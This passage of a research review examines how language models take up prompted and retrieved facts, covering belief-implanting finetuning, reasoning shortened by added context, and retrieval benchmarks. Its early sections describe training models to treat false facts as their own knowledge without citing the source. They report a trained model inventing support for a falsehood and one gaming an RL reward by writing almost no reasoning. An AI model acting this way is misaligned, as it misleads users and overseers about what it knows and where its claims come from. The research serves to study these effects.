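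A probe can tell two kinds of statement apart without detecting disbelief. Examination of one adversarial probe showed that it responded partly to how normal or surprising a statement seemed. The synthetic documents used words for surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have picked up on their style.

### When a search result contradicts the weights

Slocum and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to how models usually encounter retrieved facts. When a web search in a simulated task returned a detailed account of the truth to an SDF model, the model's apparent belief in the implanted falsehood dropped substantially. The original model had learned the truth in pretraining, but it often adopted the false account when a search returned it.

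The researchers also presented the same accounts in other ways. System prompts changed the answers least, and web search results changed them most. The main experiment relied on system prompts, so it may understate how readily a model accepts what it finds in a search. But these models answered plain questions with the search results still in context. They may have been deferring to the results, and might have abandoned those claims in a debate.

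A source's apparent authority mattered much less in training. The researchers rewrote the SDF documents to cite famous institutions, invented ones or none at all, and the model's belief hardly changed. They also began every document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. This weakened belief in egregious facts but had little or no effect on the others. If source labels explain why models treat retrieved facts differently, the effect seems to come from labels the model reads as it answers, since labels in its training documents mostly made little difference.

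### Training a model to treat prompted facts as its own

SDF requires new training for every fact or set of facts. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to treat any fact in its prompt as something it already knew. They worked mainly with Qwen3-8B and put each fact in the system prompt inside a tag that marked it as a fact. One example was "Apple Inc. was founded in 1995 by Bill Gates in Seattle, Washington."

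The main measure is the *belief rate*, the share of responses that act on the fact without naming the tag or the prompt as its source. A second language model judges this by reading each response, including the reasoning trace. If 60 of 100 responses use the false founding date of Apple, but 45 of those say something like "the provided facts state", the belief rate is 15%.

By this measure, the original Qwen3-8B hardly believed the facts. On the generality tests, when it followed a fact from the prompt, it almost always named the source. In a separate test on 80 facts, it acted on the fact in 30% of responses, but did so without naming the source in only 8% of responses.

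A model that reasons correctly from a fact but says where it found it fails this test, so a low belief rate is not evidence of poor reasoning, even though the result at first resembles the common observation that a model passes on what it read instead of adopting it. Whether a model cites the prompt as its source may also depend on how the prompt presents the fact. In the Fibonacci transcripts, the prompted Llama model cited Marconi's research, perhaps because its prompt described evidence for the claim instead of just calling it a fact.

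To raise the belief rate, Sutradhar and Roger used what they call prompt-conditioned SDF:

1. They generated thousands of false facts and, for each one, a set of documents that treated it as true.
2. Each training example put a fact in the tag, followed by one of its documents.
3. They computed the loss only on the document, so the model learned to write as if whatever appeared in the tag were true.
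4. They mixed in examples with true facts, irrelevant facts or no fact, so that the model would otherwise behave normally.

They then tested the model on facts it had never seen in training. On simple questions, the belief rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts. It reached 0.86 after 10,000, a gain of about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in facts beyond the first 100. These figures may include answers that named the prompt, since the rate without such answers is given in an appendix as about 0.54 after 100 facts and 0.76 after 4,000. On claims from two public datasets, the belief rate rose from about 0.16 to 0.6 over the same range.

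The same sentence in the same place can therefore have quite different effects, depending on how the model has learned to treat such sentences. This favours explanations based on training, such as trained deference or source labelling, over explanations based on a fixed limit on what a model can do with text in its context.

The trained model also used the facts in reasoning. On causal questions and Fermi estimates, it came close to models trained with SDF on the specific fact, except for events after the training cutoff. For example, when asked how old Apple was, it wrote that it remembered Apple being founded in 1995, assumed the current year was 2023, and answered 28. On downstream tasks, it still mentioned the prompt far more often than the SDF models did.

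### Where prompted beliefs remain weaker

Events after the training cutoff were the exception on every generality test. Sutradhar and Roger's explanation is that the model has no earlier knowledge of these events, so it attributes them to the prompt. This matters for ordinary use because people often search the web for recent news.

Models also abandoned prompted facts more readily under push-back. In this test, the user asks about a fact, then says that reliable sources contradict it, and finally claims to have confirmed this in authoritative references. In a run on 80 facts, the original model still asserted the false fact at the end of 0.6% of conversations, compared with 47% for the model with prompt-conditioned SDF. Models that had undergone SDF on the specific fact did so more often.

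A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, named the prompt as its source more often. After similar training, it acted on about 90% of the facts in the prompt, but at most 20% of the time did so without mentioning the prompt. It may be better at distinguishing what it read in the prompt from what it learned in training.

### Checking for hidden disbelief

A model might represent a fact as false even when its output doesn't mention the fact's source. Sutradhar and Roger tested for this with a *Jacobian lens*, which translates a hidden state from the middle of the network into words. The Jacobian is a table of how much each number in the final hidden state would change if each number in the middle one changed slightly. They used an approximate Jacobian to convert the middle state into a final one, which the output layer turns into a ranked list of tokens. They then counted how many of the top ten tokens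 were words such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese.

In one set of readings, taken just after the model had read the fact, the original model averaged 0.53 such words in its top ten when the tag contained a false fact and 0.007 when it contained a true one. After prompt-conditioned SDF, the averages were 0.013 and 0.010, so the lens no longer showed a difference between false and true facts.

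That result has at least two possible explanations. The model may have come to represent the facts as true, or it may have learned not to question anything in the tag. False statements placed in the system prompt without the tag gave readings of 0.31 to 0.34 in the trained models, compared with nearly zero inside the tag. The original model's reading without the tag was 1.74, so training had reduced the signs of disbelief outside the tag too, though less completely than inside it. The readings also did not predict which facts the model with prompt-conditioned SDF would defend under push-back, which they should have done if they measured how strongly it believed them.

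Sutradhar and Roger then added a stage of reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce answers that earn more reward. They rewarded answers that treated the fact as true and never mentioned the tag or the prompt, even in the reasoning trace. This raised the belief rate further and matched SDF on some tests of the specific fact.

The belief rate is harder to trust after this stage because the reward is essentially the same measure. A model could earn the reward by learning not to mention the tag, without treating the fact any differently. In an early run, the model reached a perfect belief rate of 1.0 by writing almost no reasoning. The researchers adjusted the training to prevent this and used different questions for their main tests, but they warn that the problem may remain.

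The Jacobian lens is a partial safeguard because the reward did not depend on it. After reinforcement learning, the model was less likely to stand by facts with higher falsity readings when challenged (correlation −0.37). The readings therefore seem to carry some information about that model's beliefs, although they predicted nothing before reinforcement learning.

### False facts and honest sources

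Both studies tested false facts, which usually conflict with the truth the model has already learned. A prompted model that goes back to 350°F when challenged is right to do so. Its reversal shows that the prompt did not erase what it had learned, but is weak evidence of how firmly models hold retrieved facts that nothing contradicts. A model that has read the Hallsey notice and is then told to rely on common sense has no other timetable to fall back on. Challenging models about true facts that were absent from their training data would be a better test of retrieved facts in general.

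Training a model on falsehoods can also make it more likely to treat other invented things as real. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real or fictional. The original model gave "real" an average probability of under 1%. After SDF on a single false fact, the average was 34%, compared with 12% after prompt-conditioned SDF. An SDF model may therefore stick to a false fact when challenged partly because it has become less able to tell what is real.

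These scores also penalise a model for naming its source, which users often need. If a travel plan cites the council notice, the traveller can check whether the notice is still current. Presenting the same claim as the model's own knowledge hides its source, and the trained models sometimes invented support for the claim. A version of the open model OLMo was told that Apple's own history gives the company's birthplace as Cupertino in 1976, but it still gave Seattle in 1995. It supplied a street address and attributed the confusion to a rebranding in 2006. Sutradhar and Roger describe their method as a research tool rather than a technique for deployed models.

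A test would be more informative if it scored the use of a fact and the naming of its source separately. An author who wants to influence a model might prefer it to absorb an idea without attribution, but the model's users have good reason to want the source. Qwen3.6-27B would do well on both scores, since it acted on nearly all the facts in its prompt and usually named their source.

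## What added text does to the length and quality of reasoning

A model can act on every fact in its prompt and still think less carefully than with a shorter prompt. Researchers can measure this fairly directly from reasoning traces by counting the tokens and checking which steps the model leaves out. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five reasoning models the same problems with and without other text in the prompt. The models nearly always wrote shorter traces when the other text was present, in one case 74% shorter.

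This is the most direct evidence that a fuller context makes models reason less. But the added text in the main experiments was irrelevant to the problems, so the results can't show how models treat useful retrieved facts.

A shorter trace isn't necessarily worse. A model with the Hallsey notice in its prompt doesn't need to use 200 tokens trying to recall the ferry timetable. But the trace loses useful reasoning if the model also stops checking whether the vet can reach her surgery by eight on Monday. To tell these cases apart, we need to know what was dropped from the trace and whether accuracy also fell.

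### Olympiad problems after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare

Rodionov and colleagues used 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems from a set called IMOAnswerBench and 198 PhD-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond. They compared a prompt that contained only the problem with three alternatives:

- *Long input.* The problem came after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, which the prompt labelled as old data.
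- *Multi-turn.* The model had already answered an unrelated problem earlier in the conversation.
- *Subtask.* The prompt contained two independent problems, and the researchers averaged the results.

These are the results for the olympiad problems with and without Shakespeare:

| Model | Reasoning tokens, problem alone | Reasoning tokens, with Shakespeare | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy, with Shakespeare |
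|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 24,180 | 11,876 | 73.8% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28,771 | 16,415 | 74.5% | 67.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9,240 | 6,252 | 72.7% | 67.0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 29,615 | 23,380 | 74.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23,090 | 19,879 | 82.8% | 80.3% |

The models that shortened their traces by the largest percentage also lost the most accuracy, except on the science questions. There, Gemini 3 Flash cut its traces by 74% after an unrelated question, from 12,927 tokens to 3,334, but its accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 88.7%. It evidently didn't need most of the tokens it dropped. With Shakespeare in the prompt, gpt-oss-120b cut its traces by 66%, and its accuracy fell much further, from 78.3% to 57.6%.

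The researchers ran 30 of the olympiad problems 50 times each on Gemma and gpt-oss, and most of the loss was on medium and hard problems. This suggests that the models had been checking more than they needed to on easy problems.

On MATH-500, a set of easier mathematics problems, even a few hundred tokens of added Shakespeare shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning traces by 18%, and longer passages cut them by about half. The effect was much weaker with the model's reasoning mode switched off, when its answers became only 19% shorter. The one clear exception was Kimi K2, which wrote slightly longer traces for the olympiad problems when it had already answered another question.

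In an appendix, the researchers tested whether the topic of the added text matters by replacing Shakespeare with olympiad lemmas (small results used to prove larger ones) and their proofs. The traces of gpt-oss and Qwen3.5-27B were slightly shorter than with Shakespeare, at 11,055 and 15,465 tokens, and accuracy was almost the same. Mathematical text therefore had about the same effect as unrelated text, as the load explanation predicts. But the researchers had not chosen the lemmas to help with the particular problems, so the lemmas were closer to distractors than to useful facts.

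### The checks that go missing

Rodionov and colleagues then looked for the point in each trace where the model first stated a possible answer. These are the average numbers of tokens before and after that point on MATH-500:

| Model | Before the first answer, problem alone | Before the first answer, with Shakespeare | After the first answer, problem alone | After the first answer, with Shakespeare |
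|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 797 | 698 | 2,624 | 1,677 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 574 | 516 | 4,115 | 2,029 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 656 | 638 | 1,273 | 589 |

At least 90% of the reduction in reasoning length came after the first answer. The models took almost as long as before to reach an answer, but spent much less time checking it.

One possible reason is that the traces themselves differed, for example because the models happened to find neater solutions. To rule this out, the researchers removed the last 64 tokens from nearly finished traces by Qwen3-32B and had the model write 64 new ones. The reasoning up to that point was identical, and only the amount of Shakespeare in the prompt varied. The model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens in 21% of cases with no added text, 26% with 128 tokens of Shakespeare and 46% with 16,000 tokens. The word "wait", which often introduces a check of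 earlier reasoning, appeared in 11% of the continuations with no added text and 5% of those with 16,000 tokens.

In one of these traces, the model worked out that 196 has nine divisors and confirmed it by a second method. It then started another check when there was no added text, whereas it gave the answer when 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare were added. Stopping there was sensible, but a model that stops sooner on every problem will also stop sooner when its first answer is wrong.

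The researchers report the same trend in other models, but the Gemma results are less clear. Adding Shakespeare text barely changed how often Gemma finished its own baseline traces (35.0% without it and 35.5% with it), whereas adding an earlier conversation raised the rate to 56.8%. Added text may therefore suppress checking in different ways in different models.

The plays did not seem to confuse the models. In a few traces, Qwen3-32B considered whether a mathematics problem came from *Coriolanus*, concluded that it didn't, and continued. But it expressed more confidence in its work when the plays were in the prompt. The researchers interrupted traces it had written with Shakespeare in the prompt and asked it to rate its partial solution on a ten-step scale. It gave the top rating to 85.4% of these traces when the prompt contained 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare, and to 41.2% of the same traces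 when the researchers removed the plays. Higher confidence gives a model less reason to check its answer, but this doesn't explain why irrelevant text would raise its confidence.

### Longer traces do not restore all the accuracy

If the missing checks caused the loss of accuracy, making the models check should restore it. Rodionov and colleagues took traces that Gemma and Qwen3.5-27B had written for the olympiad problems with Shakespeare's plays in the prompt, and appended "Wait, let's check everything again". The models then continued with the plays either kept in the prompt or removed.

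| Condition | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare, no extra check | 67.0% | 67.8% |
| Extra check with Shakespeare still in the prompt | 68.3% | 68.5% |
| Extra check after removing Shakespeare | 71.8% | 69.3% |
| Problem alone from the start | 72.7% | 74.5% |

The extra check helped only slightly when the plays were in the prompt. When the plays were removed before the check, Gemma recovered most of its lost accuracy, so its checks had become less effective as well as less frequent. Qwen still recovered less than a quarter of its loss, perhaps because it had already reached wrong answers that a final review could not correct.

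A prompt that demanded the greatest possible effort didn't solve the problem either. It made gpt-oss write about 14% more with or without Shakespeare, so the plays still cut its traces by 51%. Its accuracy with Shakespeare fell slightly, from 64.0% to 61.8%. The other two models became more accurate with the plays included, Gemma rising from 67.0% to 70.9% and Qwen from 67.8% to 70.5%. Qwen improved even though its traces became slightly shorter, so the prompt may have helped it use its tokens better.

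Fine-tuning restored the reasoning traces to almost their full length. The researchers trained Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion weights, on reasoning examples that often began with Shakespeare or unrelated conversations. With 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare in the prompt, the fine-tuned model averaged 2,806 reasoning tokens on MATH-500, compared with 2,869 when given the problem alone. But its accuracy fell from 96.1% to 93.8%. With 32,000 tokens of unrelated conversation, accuracy fell to 89.8%, a loss at least as large as the original model's.

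Short traces therefore seem to be partly a habit that training can change. The remaining loss of accuracy must have another cause, because the retrained model wrote nearly as much as before but still made more mistakes.

### Length without distraction

The length of the context is itself a likely contributor. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put the information needed for a problem at the start of the prompt, the question at the end, and up to 30,000 tokens of filler between them. They separately tested whether the model could still find everything it needed by asking it to repeat the information and the question word for word.

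With about 30,000 tokens of essays in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B repeated 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice exam problems exactly, about as many as with no essays, but its accuracy on the problems fell by 24.2%. A model can evidently copy a passage perfectly and still reason with it less well than in a shorter prompt.

Even filler with no words could disrupt the reasoning. In one example, the prompt contained x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46, followed by 25,000 spaces and then a question about the value of x3. The model wrote that x2 was 100, but three steps later it wrote that it could not find x3 because it did not have the value of x2.

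Du and colleagues also blocked the models from attending to the filler, so the only difference from a short prompt was the greater distance between the information and the question. Accuracy still fell by a similar amount. This drop is hard to explain as distraction, and it suggests that some of the harm comes from how models handle distant positions in the text.

The commercial models in the study mostly did better. GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 percentage points on any task, and Gemini gained between 6 and 9 points on school mathematics. Claude 3.5 appears to have lost 67.6 points on the exam questions, but the paper gives identical figures for Claude on two different tasks, so its results may contain an error. These models all date from around 2024. The newer models that Rodionov and colleagues tested on olympiad problems lost between 2.5 and 9.8 points when 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare were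 added, so the problem has probably shrunk but not disappeared.

As a remedy, Du and colleagues suggest having the model first repeat the relevant information, then answer from a new, short prompt that contains only that information and the question. This improved GPT-4o's score on RULER, a benchmark of long-context tasks, by up to 4%.

### When some of the added text is useful

Search results usually mix useful and irrelevant text, unlike Shakespeare or blank spaces, which contain nothing the model needs. *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called DeR² to separate the effects of useful and irrelevant text. PhD students wrote questions based on theoretical papers from 2023 to 2025 and listed the concepts, such as theorems or formulas, needed to answer each one. They then collected documents that explained those concepts, along with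 distractors on the same topic that did not.

Fourteen models answered the questions under four conditions. These are the average scores and the results for four of the models:

| Model | No documents | Relevant documents and distractors | Relevant documents only | Key concepts stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 | 55.9% | 51.2% | 62.9% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.8% | 71.1% | 71.4% | 83.8% |
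| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.5% | 66.0% | 64.8% | 78.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.2% | 53.7% | 68.3% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 49.3% | 40.0% | 52.0% | 72.4% |

Twelve of the 14 models did worse with the full set of documents than with none. The other two, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, each gained more than five points.

Ying and colleagues attribute many of the losses to a failure of "mode switching", in which a model that receives documents drops a workable line of reasoning from its own knowledge but fails to build a new one from the documents. If they are right, retrieved facts can displace reasoning that the model would otherwise have done.

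All 14 models scored higher with only the relevant documents than with no documents, which is a problem for this view. Reading documents did not in general stop them from reasoning. The losses appeared when distractors were added, which changed several things at once: the prompt was longer, the useful passages were harder to find, and some of them may have been missing.

Passages could go missing because the researchers shortened long inputs to 30,000 characters, roughly 5,000 words, by deleting the middle. Each question had 6.5 documents on average, and it is unclear from the description of the method whether the limit applied to each document or to the whole set. If it applied to the whole set, adding distractors would often have pushed relevant passages into the deleted part, and scores would have fallen without any change in how the models reasoned.

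Missing passages probably aren't the full explanation, though. Adding distractors lowered GPT-5.2's score by only 0.3 points, so the model kept nearly all its gain from the relevant documents. If it received the same shortened text as the other models, much of the useful material must still have been in the prompt. A cleaner test would replace the distractors with the same amount of Shakespeare and keep every relevant passage in the prompt.

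The choice of questions also makes documents look less useful than they would be for facts that are new to the model. The question writers kept a question only if an older model, such as DeepSeek-R1, failed it three times without the concepts. This was meant to exclude questions that models could answer from their weights, but the 14 models still answered more than half of the remaining questions without documents. Some of these models were newer than the ones used for filtering. A model can also fail three times by chance. If it answers a question correctly 30% of the time, it has a 34% chance of failing three times in a row. When a model can already answer a question, documents add little and can distract it.

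The same selection process probably inflates the benefit of stating the concepts, because the older model also had to answer correctly at least once when given them. Even so, the 75.4% average is good evidence that models can reason with facts in the context. The list of concepts was also text in the prompt, and it helped the models far more than the full documents did. The models seem to have had more trouble finding the right concepts in the documents than using those concepts.

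Ying and colleagues also analysed the models' errors, but their analysis does not measure mode switching because none of its four error categories was a failed switch. They had a single model, Doubao 1.6, label wrong answers with categories such as a missing concept or faulty reasoning. For the five models they examined, the results were nearly the same with and without documents. Out of 50 wrong answers per model, Doubao found a missing concept in about 40 with the full set of documents and 39 with none. The counts for faulty reasoning were also about 40 and 39.

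Doubao also judged which of the necessary concepts appeared in each model's reasoning. The five models used about 28% of these concepts whether they had no documents, the relevant documents, or the full set, but 69% when the prompt listed the concepts. The relevant documents don't seem to have increased the use of these concepts, yet they raised average scores from 55.2% to 61.7%. Either the documents helped in some other way or Doubao missed some of the concepts. Doubao also graded the answers, so any bias it had could have affected both results.

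### When documents save the model work

Models can also give much better answers with shorter reasoning traces. In *IRB*, Do, Taleka and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 questions from recent Wikipedia articles and tested models with and without the top five documents from a search. They report in an appendix that all four reasoning models they tested wrote fewer reasoning tokens with the documents. On questions that needed only one fact, accuracy rose from 39.4% to 83.5% for GPT-5 and from 15.4% to 80.4% for gpt-oss-120b.

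This looks like efficiency. Google Research found that reasoning traces for factual questions mostly help a model recall the answer. If so, a model can skip the recall when a document states the answer.

The questions with false premises are a partial exception. Do and colleagues changed a detail in 200 of the questions, for example by asking which geological formation in Peru contains a certain fossil when the real one is in another country. The right response was to point out the mistake. The appendix also shows what happened when a model had spotted the mistake without documents and the search then returned the right ones:

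| Model | Still right, ordinary questions | Still right, false premises |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.9% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 94.8% | 55.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.7% | 35.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.3% | 22.1% |

When given the evidence, three of the models often answered questions they had previously rejected. They may have found a matching passage and answered without checking the rest of the question. But some of these sets of rejected questions were very small, since gpt-oss had spotted only about 23 of the 200 false premises without documents. DeepSeek-R1 also tended to label any question as false, so its earlier successes were partly luck. And overall, GPT-5 spotted more false premises with documents (50.5%) than without them (24%). These results don't show that the shorter traces caused the mistakes.

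In *LIR3AG*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3 retrieved documents with 500 multi-hop questions from HotpotQA and had GPT-4o-mini classify the reasoning traces. In 58.8% of the traces, Qwen3 reasoned directly from the documents with little use of its own knowledge. In 39.0%, it compared the documents with its own knowledge or used that knowledge to fill gaps. The remaining 2.2% were unclear.

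The 58.8% includes simple inference from retrieved facts, so it is not a rate of summarising. One example uses a separate fact about each of two films to conclude that both are documentaries. The second kind of reasoning usually occurred when the documents were irrelevant, and it tended to be longer because the model first had to determine that they didn't contain the answer and then try to recall it.

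This seems to contradict the finding that irrelevant text shortens traces. The results probably differ because an olympiad problem contains all the information needed to solve it, so the model can ignore added text from Shakespeare's plays. Answering a question about two films requires facts about them, and the model has to do more work if the documents don't supply those facts.

Chen and colleagues also compared Qwen3's answers with reasoning switched on and off. They scored the answers using F1, which measures how closely the words of an answer match the correct one on a scale from 0 to 100. On 2WikiMultihopQA, another set of multi-hop questions, reasoning raised the 32-billion-weight model's score by 13 points when it had documents to read and by 1 point when it had to rely on memory. The 8-billion-weight model also gained more with documents, but the 14-billion-weight model gained more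 without them.

Some of that benefit comes from sorting the documents. In Chen and colleagues' method, a helper model discards irrelevant passages and arranges the rest in the order the reasoning requires. Qwen3-8B then answers without a reasoning trace of its own. With GPT-4o-mini as the helper, this scored 46.4 on MuSiQue, a harder set of questions, compared with 37.9 for Qwen3-8B with ordinary retrieval and a trace. When Qwen3-8B was also the helper, the score was only 34.4, so answering well without a trace depended on a stronger model doing some of the reasoning first.

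### Documents that arrive after the reasoning has started

In the experiments so far, the documents came before the reasoning. A search agent often thinks for a while, runs a search and then continues, so its own earlier reasoning may interfere with how it uses the results. In *Knowledge Integration Decay in Search-Augmented Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Yu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this with three open reasoning models. They varied how much the model had written before its first search and ensured that the search results always included every document needed for the answer.

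The more the models had written before the search, the worse they did. To explain this, Yu and colleagues measured where the tokens of the retrieved documents directed their attention:

interference = average of log(attention to earlier reasoning / attention to the document)

A token's interference is the log of the ratio between its attention to the earlier reasoning and its attention to the document. If 30% of a token's attention goes to the earlier reasoning and 10% to the document, its interference is log 3, or about 1.1. Average interference across the document's tokens rose sharply as the earlier reasoning grew, and the researchers conclude that the reasoning distorts how the model represents what it reads.

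Some of that rise is automatic. If attention were spread evenly over all the text, doubling the length of the reasoning would still add log 2, or about 0.7. The choice of questions could also explain part of the fall in scores. Yu and colleagues kept only questions that the model had failed in all eight attempts without documents, so a long trace before the search was probably leading to a wrong answer. The model may have tended to keep a conclusion it had already reached, whatever the length of the trace.

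Their remedy, Self-Anchored Knowledge Encoding (SAKE), places the retrieved documents both at the start of the context and in their usual position after the reasoning. The model can then process one copy that earlier reasoning can't affect. These are the F1 scores of Qwen3-30B on MuSiQue:

| Position of the documents | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the reasoning | 25.3 | 14.8 | 5.9 |
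| Twice after the reasoning | 26.6 | 10.2 | 7.1 |
| At the start only | 31.4 | 16.5 | 13.2 |
| At the start and after the reasoning (SAKE) | 35.2 | 18.0 | 14.6 |

Repeating the documents after the reasoning made little consistent difference, so position seems to matter more than repetition. An even simpler method, giving Qwen3-30B ten documents from a single search before it began to reason, scored 32.0, 22.0 and 15.8, better than SAKE on the three-hop and four-hop questions. SAKE did better on most other tests, but it lengthens the context with every search, which the experiments with filler suggest is itself a drawback.

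Reasoning can make it harder for a model to copy a fact. In *RecaLLM*, Whitecross and Rahimi (2026) gave five open models with 7 to 8 billion weights a long list of keys and values. The prompt either named the key to look up or gave a mathematics problem whose answer was the key. The models usually solved the problem, but then looked up the value much less accurately than when the prompt named the key. Even when the researchers supplied the right key and the exact text leading up to the value, the models often invented the value. Whitecross and Rahimi call this "lost in thought". This result limits the copying explanation, which assumes that models can easily copy what they have read.

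They then trained two models to pause during their reasoning and quote from the context. The model writes a marker to begin a quotation. Until it writes a closing marker, the program allows only tokens that continue a passage in the context, so the model can choose what to quote but cannot misquote it. On lookups that followed a mathematics problem, the accuracy of the version based on Qwen2.5-7B rose from 23.0% to 97.6% with short contexts and from 7.5% to 86.3% with long ones.

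Exact quotation was less useful when the model had to combine facts. Whitecross and Rahimi trained another version in the same way but let it write its quotations freely. This version was 72.1% accurate on lookups after reasoning, against 92.8% for the version that could not misquote. But it scored higher on multi-hop questions, 70.2 against 62.2, perhaps because it could paraphrase a passage to fit the question.

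## Benchmark results on retrieval-augmented generation

Most research on retrieval reports how many questions a model answers correctly with and without documents, not how the model uses them. These scores don't show whether the model copied an answer or inferred it, but they are informative when compared across questions that need different amounts of reasoning. If a model could only repeat what it retrieved, documents should improve its answers to questions about single facts but help little with harder questions.

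Retrieval helps most with rare, recent or specialised facts. It often also helps with exam questions in science and mathematics, though stronger models tend to gain less. It can lower scores when the model can already answer correctly without it or when the search returns the wrong passages.

### Blending retrieved words into a prediction

Some of the evidence that retrieval helps memory but not reasoning comes from a design that puts no documents in the context. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, introduced the k-nearest-neighbour language model, or kNN-LM. It works in four steps:

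1. A trained language model reads a collection of text once. For every token, the program stores the token together with the model's hidden state just before it.
2. When the model is about to write a token, the program finds the k stored states nearest to the current one (1,024 of them in the original experiments).
3. Each of these neighbours votes for the token stored with it. A neighbour at distance d has a vote of weight e⁻ᵈ, so near ones count for more. Dividing each token's votes by the total gives a probability, p_kNN.
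4. The program blends this with the model's own prediction, p_LM:

p = λ · p_kNN + (1 − λ) · p_LM

λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to the neighbours. The best value was 0.25 when the stored text was the model's own training data, and 0.65 when a model trained on Wikipedia predicted text from books.

Suppose a model has written "Ferries to Hallsey do not run on" and gives "Sundays" a probability of 10%. Its three nearest neighbours are "Sundays" at distance 1, "Sundays" at distance 2 and "Mondays" at distance 2. Their weights are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.135, so p_kNN for "Sundays" is 0.503/0.638, or 0.79. With λ at 0.25, the blended probability is 0.25 × 0.79 + 0.75 × 0.10, or about 27%.

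Khandelwal and colleagues found that language models predicted text much better when they could look up similar passages. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 18 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely tokens. A model trained on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia had a perplexity of 19.59. When it could also search three billion tokens, its perplexity fell to 13.73, lower than the 15.17 of a model trained on all three billion. Retrieval helped most with rare patterns such as names and facts.

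The same blending can turn a correct inference into a wrong one. Suppose the model has learned the Hallsey timetable and is completing the sentence "To be at the surgery at eight on Monday, the vet has to cross by". It gives "Saturday" 40% and "Sunday" 30%. The most similar stored sentences are about people who travel the evening before an appointment, so they all continue with "Sunday". With λ at 0.25, "Saturday" falls to 30% and "Sunday" rises to 47.5%. Even if the council notice is in the collection, it can only add probability to "Sundays" after "do not run on".

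Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, found failures of this kind when they added nearest-neighbour search to three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. One question was which actor had starred in *Stargate SG-1* and appeared as a guest in *Twin Peaks*. The model alone gave the correct answer, Don S. Davis, but with neighbours from sentences about *Stargate*, it gave the name of another cast member. In another case, the correct count of musical instruments was 11, but the model's answer was 10 because the neighbours raised the probability of numbers that had followed phrases such as "with a total completion time of".

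Reported scores rose on eight of nine tasks that rely mainly on memory or pattern matching, such as telling whether a review is positive. Scores on reasoning tasks mostly fell, though usually by less than a percentage point. One of the larger drops was on school mathematics problems, where Llama 2 7B's score fell from 14.8% to 12.1%.

The researchers then made retrieval "perfect" by ensuring that the right answer was always among the neighbours. Llama 3 8B's score on HotpotQA's multi-hop questions rose from 25.1 to 49.9, so it still failed about half the time. Geng and colleagues conclude that poor retrieval can't be the only cause of the reasoning failures. But the score on Natural Questions, which mostly asks for single facts, also reached only 46.4, so the remaining failures were not specific to multi-hop questions.

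These results are a weak test of whether models can reason with retrieved facts, because each neighbour that a kNN-LM retrieves only adds to the probability of one token and never enters the model's context. When a document is in the context, the network can relate it to the question in every layer, and the model can write out intermediate steps.

### Rare facts and famous ones

Placing a document in the context also has drawbacks. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions such as who directed a given film. The paper measured each subject's popularity by monthly Wikipedia page views and tested ten models with and without a retrieved paragraph.

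Retrieval helped most with obscure subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, the largest model, a version of GPT-3, scored only 19% without retrieval. A smaller model with 2.7 billion parameters did better when given a retrieved paragraph. On popular subjects, GPT-3 did as well or better without a retrieved paragraph, as one would expect if those facts appeared often in its training data.

The results for GPT-3 on the whole set show what retrieval gained and lost:

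| GPT-3 on PopQA | Share of questions | How often the paragraph contained the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right with and without retrieval | 24% | 83% |
| Right only with retrieval | 17% | 88% |
| Right only without retrieval | 10% | 14% |
| Wrong both times | 49% | 11% |

Retrieval raised accuracy by seven percentage points overall, but it also turned right answers into wrong ones on a tenth of the questions. In most of those cases, the retrieved paragraph didn't contain the answer. The proposed remedy was to search only when the popularity of a question's subject fell below a threshold. Combined with a method in which GPT-3 wrote its own background paragraph, this reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points above the best method that treated every question the same way.

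These models date from 2022 or earlier, and PopQA questions ask only for single facts. The study provides good evidence about when a model needs to look something up, but little about reasoning.

### Retrieval against fine-tuning for new facts

In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) compared retrieval and fine-tuning as ways to give a model new facts. They collected Wikipedia articles on events in the United States from August to November 2023, after the models' training data ended, and used GPT-4 to write 910 multiple-choice questions about them. Three small models answered the questions, either with passages retrieved from the articles or after training on the articles.

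| Model | No new information | Retrieval | Fine-tuning on the articles | Fine-tuning with ten paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 87.5% | 50.4% | 58.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3% | 58.5% | 21.9% | 39.2% |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6% | 87.6% | 51.1% | 56.6% |

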